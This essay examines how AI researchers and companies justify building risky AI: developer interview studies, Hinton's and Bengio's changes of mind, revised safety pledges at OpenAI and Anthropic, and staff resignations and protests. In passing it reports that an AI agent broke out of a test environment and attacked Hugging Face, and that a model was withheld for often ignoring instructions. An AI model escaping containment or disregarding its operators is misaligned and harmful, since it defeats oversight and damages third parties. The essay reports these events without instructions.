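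Between July 2019 and July 2020, Nichol and colleagues interviewed 40 of the 76 developers of health-care AI they had contacted. Some developers played down the risks of their products or their own responsibility for those risks. Nichol and colleagues sorted these statements into eight types of their own, such as "Not in my AI", "Not my job" and "Off-label use". They call the statements moral disengagement because they resemble Bandura's examples, but say they aren't claiming that his psychological mechanism was at work.

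In interviews with developers, there was almost no overlap between those who made such denials and those who showed moral engagement, for instance by accepting some responsibility for harm. In a later analysis of the same interviews, 70% of the developers expressed some engagement, though in most cases this was only an awareness that a moral issue existed.

Whether people who are prone to moral disengagement actually behave worse is a separate question, and these interviews can't answer it.

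### When the label is unfair

One of the developers whom Nichol and colleagues quote as disengaged had raised a possible harm with the company. They discussed it, and the developer was "sort of okay" with going ahead because federal law already prohibited the harm. Nichol and colleagues file this under "Regulation prevents harms". But raising a concern and getting an answer is what one would hope a conscientious employee would do. The answer may have been wrong if the law was weak or nobody enforced it. Nichol and colleagues also quote the same developer as an example of engagement, for saying that they probably wouldn't work at the company if they didn't think patients would benefit.

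Another developer said that a doctor deciding on gut feeling was scarier than a computer making the prediction. This fits Bandura's advantageous comparison, but it is also a testable claim about medicine. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the doctors, the comparison is a good reason to use it.

Leaving a decision to others is reasonable if they have agreed to make it, know enough to make it and have the power to stop the work. An engineer who maintains a frontier company's data storage can fairly leave biological weapons tests to the team that runs them. If she knows that managers overruled that team the last three times it asked for a delay, she can no longer rely on it to stop dangerous work. Many of the people who told Hagtvedt and colleagues in 2018 and 2019 that society or regulators should deal with the dangers were leaving them to no specific person or institution. Little regulation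 existed, and none of their organizations had an established way of handling the consequences of AI.

A low estimate of the risk can be as sincere as a high one. Safety researchers have an interest in believing that AI is dangerous, as engineers have in believing that it isn't. One sign of sincerity is that a person can say what would change her mind. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this, and 22 of the interviews include milestones or evidence that would change the researcher's mind. One professor suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A sceptic who names such a milestone and then ignores it when AI reaches it is much easier to accuse of rationalizing than one who simply disagrees.

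The label seems fairest when people describe the process in themselves. Jack, who worked on models of how proteins fit together, told Hagtvedt and colleagues that he kept moral issues at the back of his mind, and that if he let them influence him, he "might not be working in this field".

### Evidence from frontier companies

The four interview studies of developers covered 176 people, all interviewed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. None of the studies targeted people who train frontier models. Someone who builds fraud detectors can sincerely say that her job has nothing to do with human extinction, but this is much harder for someone whose chief executive discusses that risk on television.

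Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research, which 20 of them considered one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. All seven current employees reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself and said that their companies encouraged these discussions. Academics were more sceptical, and some feared that colleagues would think them cranks for raising the subject.

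The people around these seven, at least, did not usually see the danger as remote. This matches Coxon's description of Anthropic better than his description of OpenAI, where he thought many people had not grasped the stakes. But Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get 25 participants, and found ten of them through professional connections and recommendations. Employees who never think about the danger were probably less likely to accept an interview about it.

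The interviewers also didn't ask whether the researchers felt personally responsible. Talking openly about a danger may make people feel more responsible for it, or it may reassure them that somebody else is dealing with it. One frontier researcher reported being "impressed" that the company's leaders were aware of these worries and brought them up themselves. That could be a well-founded judgement about the leaders or displacement of responsibility. To tell which, one would have to know what the researcher would do if the leaders stopped worrying.

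## How justifications change over time

A researcher who said in 2018 that dangerous AI was decades away can hardly say that now. If she is still building it, she probably gives another reason, perhaps that a rival would otherwise build a worse version. She may have reconsidered her work as the danger came closer and found a good reason to continue, or she may have decided to continue first and then looked for a new reason to give people.

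A single change of reason is weak evidence that someone is rationalizing. Suppose one researcher in five is a rationalizer who always finds a replacement when a reason fails, while the others have another good reason half the time and otherwise stop. Then a third of the people who have replaced one failed reason and carried on are rationalizers, compared with two-thirds of those who have replaced three. This assumes that each new reason turns up only after the last one fails. If a researcher named four reasons at the start and one fails, she still has three, so her staying is not suspicious.

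### Dissonance, motivated reasoning and escalation

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957) that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their conduct, and that they relieve it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Nobody can undo a ten-year career, so people usually change the belief. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and a colleague gave students an hour of dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20 did, presumably because $20 was enough to justify the lie and $1 wasn't.

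If Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is right, a researcher who turned down a better-paid job to work on AI may believe her justification more firmly than a colleague who admits he is there for the money. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a study of nearly 5,000 people in 39 laboratories. People who freely chose to write an essay against their own opinion did not clearly move towards the essay's position more than people who had little choice.

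In "The Case for Motivated Reasoning" (1990), Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that might persuade an impartial observer. In an earlier study, she had people read an article linking caffeine to disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but men's consumption made no such difference. On Kunda's account, researchers will keep a convenient reason for as long as they can defend it, and will check the arguments for leaving more strictly than the arguments for staying. They respond to evidence, but late, which makes them hard to tell apart from cautious people who want to be sure.

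Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a course of action because it is going badly. Barry Staw's "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy" (1976) asked 240 business students to play executives dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had picked a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. When somebody else had made the choice, with the same bad result, students gave the division about $9 million. So bad news about AI may strengthen the commitment of a company's founders, while a chief executive hired later would find it easier to stop.

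### Hinton and Bengio

At a 2015 meeting in London, Hinton said he expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. According to Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI would need another 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but no longer did. He had come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies of a model can share what each one learns.

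The research was no less interesting in 2023 than in 2015, so curiosity alone doesn't explain why Hinton stopped. His belief that the danger was far away had probably mattered more than his joke to Bostrom suggested. His age may also have mattered, since a famous man of 75 gives up much less by leaving than a researcher of 30.

Bengio describes his own change of mind more harshly. He writes that he long minimized colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, "the cognitive dissonance became too much." He responded by changing his work, though Festinger would have expected most people in that position to adjust their beliefs instead. By March 2023, Bengio had signed an open letter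 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

ChatGPT showed that the danger was closer than he had thought, which disproved the first of his two reasons but not the second, because other people might still have fixed it in time. Perhaps he saw that they now had less time, or perhaps the second reason had never persuaded him much.

Bengio had a reason to tell a story of conversion, because his confession opens his call to leave the frontier companies. People tend to believe a confession because it makes the speaker look worse, but this one also helps his argument. He may also be too hard on his younger self. Many careful people thought in 2015 that human-level AI was decades away, and they could have been wrong without being biased. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same products but denied that the facts had changed in the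 way they thought, and he continued to dismiss the danger.

### Farm Hall

Hinton and Bengio both described their past motives from memory. Secret recordings from 1945 show how quickly such accounts can form.

In July of that year the British interned ten German scientists, most of whom had worked on the wartime uranium project, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. British intelligence had hidden microphones in the house. When one of the prisoners asked whether there might be any, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, laughed at the idea.

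On 6 August 1945, the German nuclear scientists interned at Farm Hall in England heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. That evening Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that the German physicists had failed because they "didn't want to do it, on principle." Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, answered that he didn't believe that, though he was thankful they hadn't succeeded. Erich Bagge thought it absurd of Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Although the German reactor had never worked, Weizsäcker was soon predicting that Germany would be remembered for the peaceful development of a uranium reactor and the Allies for the weapon.

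By 8 August the group had drafted a memorandum about their work. They left out Weizsäcker's moral reason and wrote that a bomb had not seemed feasible with the means available in Germany. Another prisoner, Max von Laue, recalled in a 1959 letter that "the version" had developed in conversations at table, led by Weizsäcker. In this version, they had not really wanted a bomb, either because there was no time to build one or because they didn't want one at all. Von Laue also wrote that he had heard nobody raise an ethical point of view, which is hard to reconcile with Weizsäcker's remark on the first evening, though this letter, too, was written long after the events.

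Robert Jungk's bestseller *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956) spread the idea that conscience had kept German physicists from building a bomb, which historians still dispute. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), argues that Heisenberg understood how to make a bomb and steered the authorities away from trying. Paul Lawrence Rose (1998) replies that Heisenberg got the physics wrong and would have built one if he could have. Both use the Farm Hall transcripts, which the British government released in 1992. On the night the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, which supports Rose. About a week later he gave his colleagues a much better calculation, which Powers takes as a sign that he had known all along. Mark Walker's explanation fits the wartime documents well. He argues that German army officials decided in early 1942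 that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, so the scientists never had to decide whether to build one.

The Farm Hall recordings can't establish what Weizsäcker felt in 1941. The British transcribed and translated only the parts they found interesting, and most of the original German is lost. But the recordings show that he offered a flattering motive within hours of the news of Hiroshima, to colleagues who had lived through the same events, and some of them disagreed. Prisoners who have just lost a war have unusually strong reasons to revise the past. A researcher explaining in 2026 why she joined an AI company in 2019 has weaker reasons, but she has had seven years to revise her account.

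### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

Companies publish dated documents, so an outsider can compare their present reasons with their old ones without relying on anybody's memory.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He thought it almost certainly wasn't, and that somebody other than Google should therefore develop it first. The race argument is thus older than OpenAI, though the feared rival has changed.

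Willison (2026) dates OpenAI's charter to April 2018. In it, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise made OpenAI's race argument conditional, but OpenAI would still decide which rivals were safety-conscious.

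In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited this clause as a protection against racing, along with a cap on investors' returns and control by a nonprofit. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, Microsoft's cap was 100 times its first investment. Investors in a 2024 funding round made their money conditional on OpenAI becoming a more ordinary company without these caps, and OpenAI reached an agreement to do so in October 2025. It also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024.

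Then, in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles and left out the promise to help a rival. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise. Altman pledged to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but *Our principles* gives no reason for this omission. A possible reason appears in a blog post from the same month, where he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said that nobody should have the ring, which is hard to reconcile with helping one project to win.

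OpenAI's case for speed has also changed. Altman used to argue that building AGI soon was safer because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", a surplus of chips that could make progress dangerously sudden once someone learned how to use them. In early 2024 he was reportedly seeking up to $7 trillion to make more chips, and Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* argued that this would bring AGI closer and make progress more sudden. A defender could answer that chips in constant use are not a surplus. In 2026 Altman attributed OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to a belief in "universal prosperity". He may have held both reasons all along, but the safety reason had become awkward by the time he stressed prosperity.

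Anthropic made its pledge in September 2023, in a policy that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the history of the pledge's escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to cover any rival about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

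In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some later safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND calls "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead.

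Some of this was already known by 2026. Anthropic had learned since 2023 that the tests were ambiguous and governments were slow, and such evidence should change a policy. But it already had competitors when it made the pledge, and it had already written an exception for them.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first, but came to think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a pause. They still worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but says the company broke promises people had relied on. Anthropic may have been right to abandon the pledge and still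 owe something to anyone who took a job there because of it.

### The failed-condition test

A test for conditional justifications has three steps:

1. Write down the fact that the justification depends on, using words from before anyone knew how things would turn out.
2. Find the date when that fact proved false.
3. See whether the person or company then changed what it did, or only what it said.

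Bengio passes. He depended on the danger being remote, he gave up that belief when ChatGPT appeared, and his conduct changed within months.

Anthropic's pledge is a harder case. In 2023 the company pledged to keep building more capable models only as long as its safeguards kept up. In May 2025 it couldn't rule out that its models had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it adopted them, which shows that the pledge did affect its conduct. By February 2026 it expected that it might be unable to meet the later requirements alone, and it rewrote the policy before reaching them and continued to build.

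On a strict reading, Anthropic failed the test, because it changed the condition when the condition might have forced it to stop. Its best defence is the escape clause, which shows that Anthropic did not invent the argument about rivals in February. But when Anthropic widened the clause, it also promised that if it ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that its lobbying fell short of what its own argument required.

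The replacement reason is also conditional. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic alone to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. If competitors slowed down, Anthropic would lose that reason to keep training.

In August, OpenAI halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In July, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model might reach the "critical" level for hacking in its own safety rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We always said we would take action", according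 to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

On 30 November, 15 weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to work such as alignment and security. Anthropic's conduct had changed in the direction one would expect from Kaplan's reason.

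But OpenAI's slowdown may not have caused Anthropic's delay. Amodei called the delay proactive, and by then Anthropic had faced resignations, a protest outside its offices and a public statement that it was not a safe AI lab. The delay also may not have cost investors much. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, so the delay was not a clear financial sacrifice that would reveal the company's motives.

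Amodei calls six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks did before.

Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This justification is conditional, but it depends on a belief inside the company, and outsiders can't tell when that belief changes. His promise about the delay is easier to test. He has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, and outsiders could check that promise if Anthropic published, before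 January, what progress would satisfy it.

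## When AI company staff object or leave

When an AI company drops a promise that persuaded someone to work there, that person can accept the company's new reason for building AI, object to it, or leave. Apart from protests over military contracts, the best-documented objections and departures were at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2026. These cases can show why particular people objected or left, but not how often people in the same conditions stay quiet, because those who do seldom explain why.

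### Lost trust and lost influence

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He had hoped the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but he told Vox that he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" (quoted in The Decoder). He told Fortune (2024) that the boardroom crisis of November 2023 had settled the matter. When Sam Altman returned as chief executive, three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

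Employees who had relied on the board to overrule a reckless chief executive now had one less reason to stay. But most of the staff had wanted Altman back, so his return reassured far more of them than it alarmed.

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, but when he left he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI, so counting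 dissenters by their parting statements would miss him.

Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 about half of the roughly 30 people who worked on AGI safety at OpenAI had left, and he described them as "individually giving up". He also told Fortune that staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI felt a "chilling effect", and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. He couldn't speak for everyone who left, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

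A researcher who stays because she has influence can give up without losing trust in anyone. If her papers don't appear and her team never gets its computers, her justification has failed even if her managers mean well.

Scott Aaronson, who was at OpenAI on a two-year leave from his university, drew a different conclusion from the same events. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that he had decided to spend his remaining months doing his best for AI safety, for instance by helping to deploy watermarks, hidden patterns that let others recognize text written by AI. He had a definite task and would be leaving that summer anyway, so he risked little by staying. OpenAI had still not released the watermark by August.

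The two departures of February 2026 differed more than news coverage suggested. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a cryptic letter that he had "achieved what I wanted here", including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to NE Herald's *Mrinank Sharma* (2026). He also wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He named no decision he objected to, so Anthropic had little to answer. The company thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

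Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week and objected to a specific decision. In an essay for The New York Times, she criticized the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had said. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. She worried that the company would find these promises harder to keep once it depended on advertising revenue. Outsiders can check over the next few years whether she was right, which they can't do with a warning that the world is in peril.

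David Robinson knew more about OpenAI's safety procedures than most people who have left the company. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He explained his resignation in early October 2026 in an Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He objected to the company's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening their safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

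According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), Robinson said he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in thinking, but that this was next to impossible because the company moved so fast. He wanted AI companies to borrow from nuclear power and aviation, where engineers design systems so that no single failure causes a disaster.

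OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Two decisions give the second claim some support. OpenAI had paused one kind of training in August, and it later cancelled the release of a model, Astra 6.1, because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. But the August pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which fits Robinson's description of a company that deals with problems as they arise. The cancelled release is better evidence for OpenAI's claim, because the company acted before customers had the model.

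### Alarming events

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Metz and Ghaffary connect the two events in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, but the attack probably wasn't the reason anyone wrote the petition. Bloomberg had already reported that employees were circulating it, and its text never mentions the attack. Hardly any of the 70 public comments in akrolsmir's copy of the list mention the attack either. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the attack a "clear and undeniable warning sign", but most of the others who gave a reason wrote about how fast AI was improving or about competition between companies. The attack may still have persuaded some people to sign and brought the petition more attention.

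Support also varied more between companies than a shared reaction to the same news would explain. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn employee counts to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, as thezvi reports. Anthropic's employees were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. Many of Anthropic's employees had joined because they worried about AI, and some, like Leike, had come from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, so they had little to fear from signing.

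OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the petition was "softpedaling". He thought if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising how it might improve commutes. thezvi replied that vaguer wording let more people sign.

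The comments show how much disagreement the wording had to cover. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe AI was developing dangerously fast yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at the same company, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google was one of the few to criticize his own employer, which he worried was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

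An alarming event can also strengthen a reason to stay. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the petition and in September published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines smarter than people in their lifetimes. They stayed at the office, wondering how to alert everyone else. Three years later he argued that the world would need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure and defend against rogue agents. This argument for building better AI systems becomes stronger if existing ones escape more often.

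Pachocki warned that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness", according to Willison. He added that racing ahead whatever the consequences seems absurd to anyone who has grasped what is at stake. But he treats accidents as reasons to build defences, so a critic could still ask what kind of accident would persuade him that OpenAI should stop.

### Agreement among colleagues

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was unusual because he had helped to make AI more capable, while most of the well-known people who left with a warning had worked on safety. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data.

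He told TIME that he left because "things are speeding up" and "they're not under control", not because of any single breakthrough (*He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Booth, 2026, reprinted in The Bhutanese). AI's rapid progress in mathematics had convinced him that things were speeding up, and the attack on Hugging Face had made the lack of control seem urgent. He said he definitely regretted his earlier work, but that the world had looked very different three years before.

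Coxon had also relied on an assumption he later doubted. While at OpenAI, he worried about superintelligence but expected governments to coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A friend tried to persuade him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world, but he carried on. By the time he resigned, he no longer thought the world was on track to prevent a global race. He appears to have had a conditional justification for the work and to have lost his willingness to do it when that justification failed. But he described the assumption only afterwards, so nobody can be sure how much it had mattered to him.

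In his last week, Coxon moved from pretraining to safety research, but this did not relieve his "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He had also discussed the decision to leave with many colleagues, who broadly agreed about the risks but stayed.

Others publicly agreed after his post. Evan Hubinger confirmed that he and his colleagues feared extinction. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless governments regulated more strongly or the companies slowed down together.

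Small differences in people's willingness to speak before others do can decide whether such agreement becomes public. Suppose five researchers all think their company is too reckless. One will say so whatever happens. A second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, so all five speak. Now suppose the second researcher is slightly more timid and needs two colleagues to speak before her. Then only the first speaks, even though all five still think the company is too reckless.

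Something similar may have happened in September 2026, but the evidence is mixed. Coxon said people at Anthropic had always debated the risks openly, and that OpenAI was more guarded, partly because so much leaked from it. Hubinger may therefore have needed much less encouragement than someone at OpenAI would have.

The size of a warning's audience is weak evidence of whether it is correct. Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about one million for Sharma's, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Lichtenberg suggests that growing opposition to data centres had prepared the public for it. He also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim, true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

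Some supporters of faster AI development thought the episode was a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. People at AI safety nonprofits spread his message quickly, which shows that they agreed with him and were well organized, but doesn't show that they arranged his resignation.

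Coxon ended his thread by asking researchers at AI companies whether they should keep their heads down because it is all happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives the question in Turkish). The researchers who replied and stayed in their jobs mostly accepted his account of the danger. Hubinger's defence was that Anthropic was trying its best. Marks explained why companies keep building but did not say whether they should, at least in the posts that Nolan quotes.

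Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these replies more shocking than the resignation, understandably, since most people would expect someone who believes such a thing to stop. But an employee who agrees with everything Coxon wrote about the danger still has a reason to stay if she thinks her leaving would change nothing or make things worse. To persuade her to leave, Coxon would need to argue that leaving helps.

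### Money and exit terms

Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer to people who think warnings about extinction are a form of advertising. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which weakens this answer, although he attacked that company just as harshly.

Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had usually worked for years, and had presumably collected their shares first. This doesn't make them less sincere. Employees have a reason to stay until their shares vest, and can then use them to pay rent while they look for other work. Anthropic's stock market flotation may therefore lead to more resignations once employees can sell, even if nothing about its safety work changes. A wave of departures then wouldn't necessarily reflect what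 employees think of the company.

From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI used employees' shares to keep them quiet after they left. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested shares, which for many made up most of their earnings there.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose at least 85% of his family's net worth. His account helped make the terms public. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the terms, and that OpenAI had never actually taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from most of the agreements, so Kokotajlo sacrificed less than he had expected. His refusal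 is still strong evidence of how much he wanted to be free to speak, because he made it before he knew the terms would be dropped.

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements also included promises of silence, though the company said it had never tied these promises to vested shares. It stopped enforcing them in the summer of 2024.

These terms make the early record hard to interpret. Someone who left OpenAI in 2021 and said nothing may have been content, or may have been protecting several million dollars. The number of public protests rose after May 2024, but part of the rise could be people who would have spoken earlier if doing so had cost them less. Some of the pressure may also remain. The pseudonymous writer Gwern claimed that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had kept the power to stop former employees from ever selling their shares. If so, former employees who offend the company could still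 lose the value of their shares.

Silence from departing staff also affects the people who remain. Coxon said he took note when members of OpenAI's safety team, including Kokotajlo, left. He might have learned less from those departures if everyone who left had signed non-disparagement agreements.

### Somewhere to go

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026, about a week and a half before Coxon resigned. He announced his departure but planned to explain it in detail later, so his move to METR could at first have passed for an ordinary job change. Coxon's post made him want to say more, and three days after it he turned his departure into a protest by publishing his reasons.

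He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, but he thought this was partly luck. He believed that even keeping AI progress at its present pace, instead of letting it accelerate, could be an improvement. He thought engineers could build the tools to do this, but that politicians lacked the will and companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law.

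Benton described colleagues who felt trapped because less conscientious people would take over if their companies stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He had a way out that they may not have had. He argued that the public can't demand a slowdown if it can't see what is happening inside the companies, and METR's job is to find out. An outside evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding without considering whether it will hurt the next product launch. Benton could therefore believe that leaving would increase his influence, which removes the usual reason to stay.

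His case doesn't generalize easily to the rest of the industry. Evaluators, government institutes and nonprofits want people who know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, whereas a pretraining researcher's skills are worth most to the companies that train the largest models. Coxon had no job arranged when he resigned. He hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting organization that Kokotajlo had started after leaving OpenAI. Coxon and Benton had also known each other since they were teenagers on Britain's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Leaving is probably easier to imagine for people whose friends have already left and founded organizations.

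A safer rival can also give staff who object somewhere to go. Leike joined Anthropic the month he left OpenAI, and Coxon made the same move two years later. But moving is no longer an option for people who decide the rival is no better. By September 2026, Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly, and he trusted no other company more.

Some people leave mainly because they can do their work better elsewhere. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely, and said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready. But he also spoke well of OpenAI as a place to work, and the company said it supported his decision, so his departure was less of a protest than Leike's.

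### Laws that protect people who speak

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter calling for a "right to warn about artificial intelligence". Robins-Early reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks* that eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks of AI come from legal work.

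They asked the companies to make four commitments:

1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company's handling of risk.
2. Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization.
3. Let employees criticize the company in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't punish anyone who reveals confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

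OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that employees could already use a tip line. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed. If she were wrong, she might give a dangerous technique to everybody, including the rivals she was most worried about.

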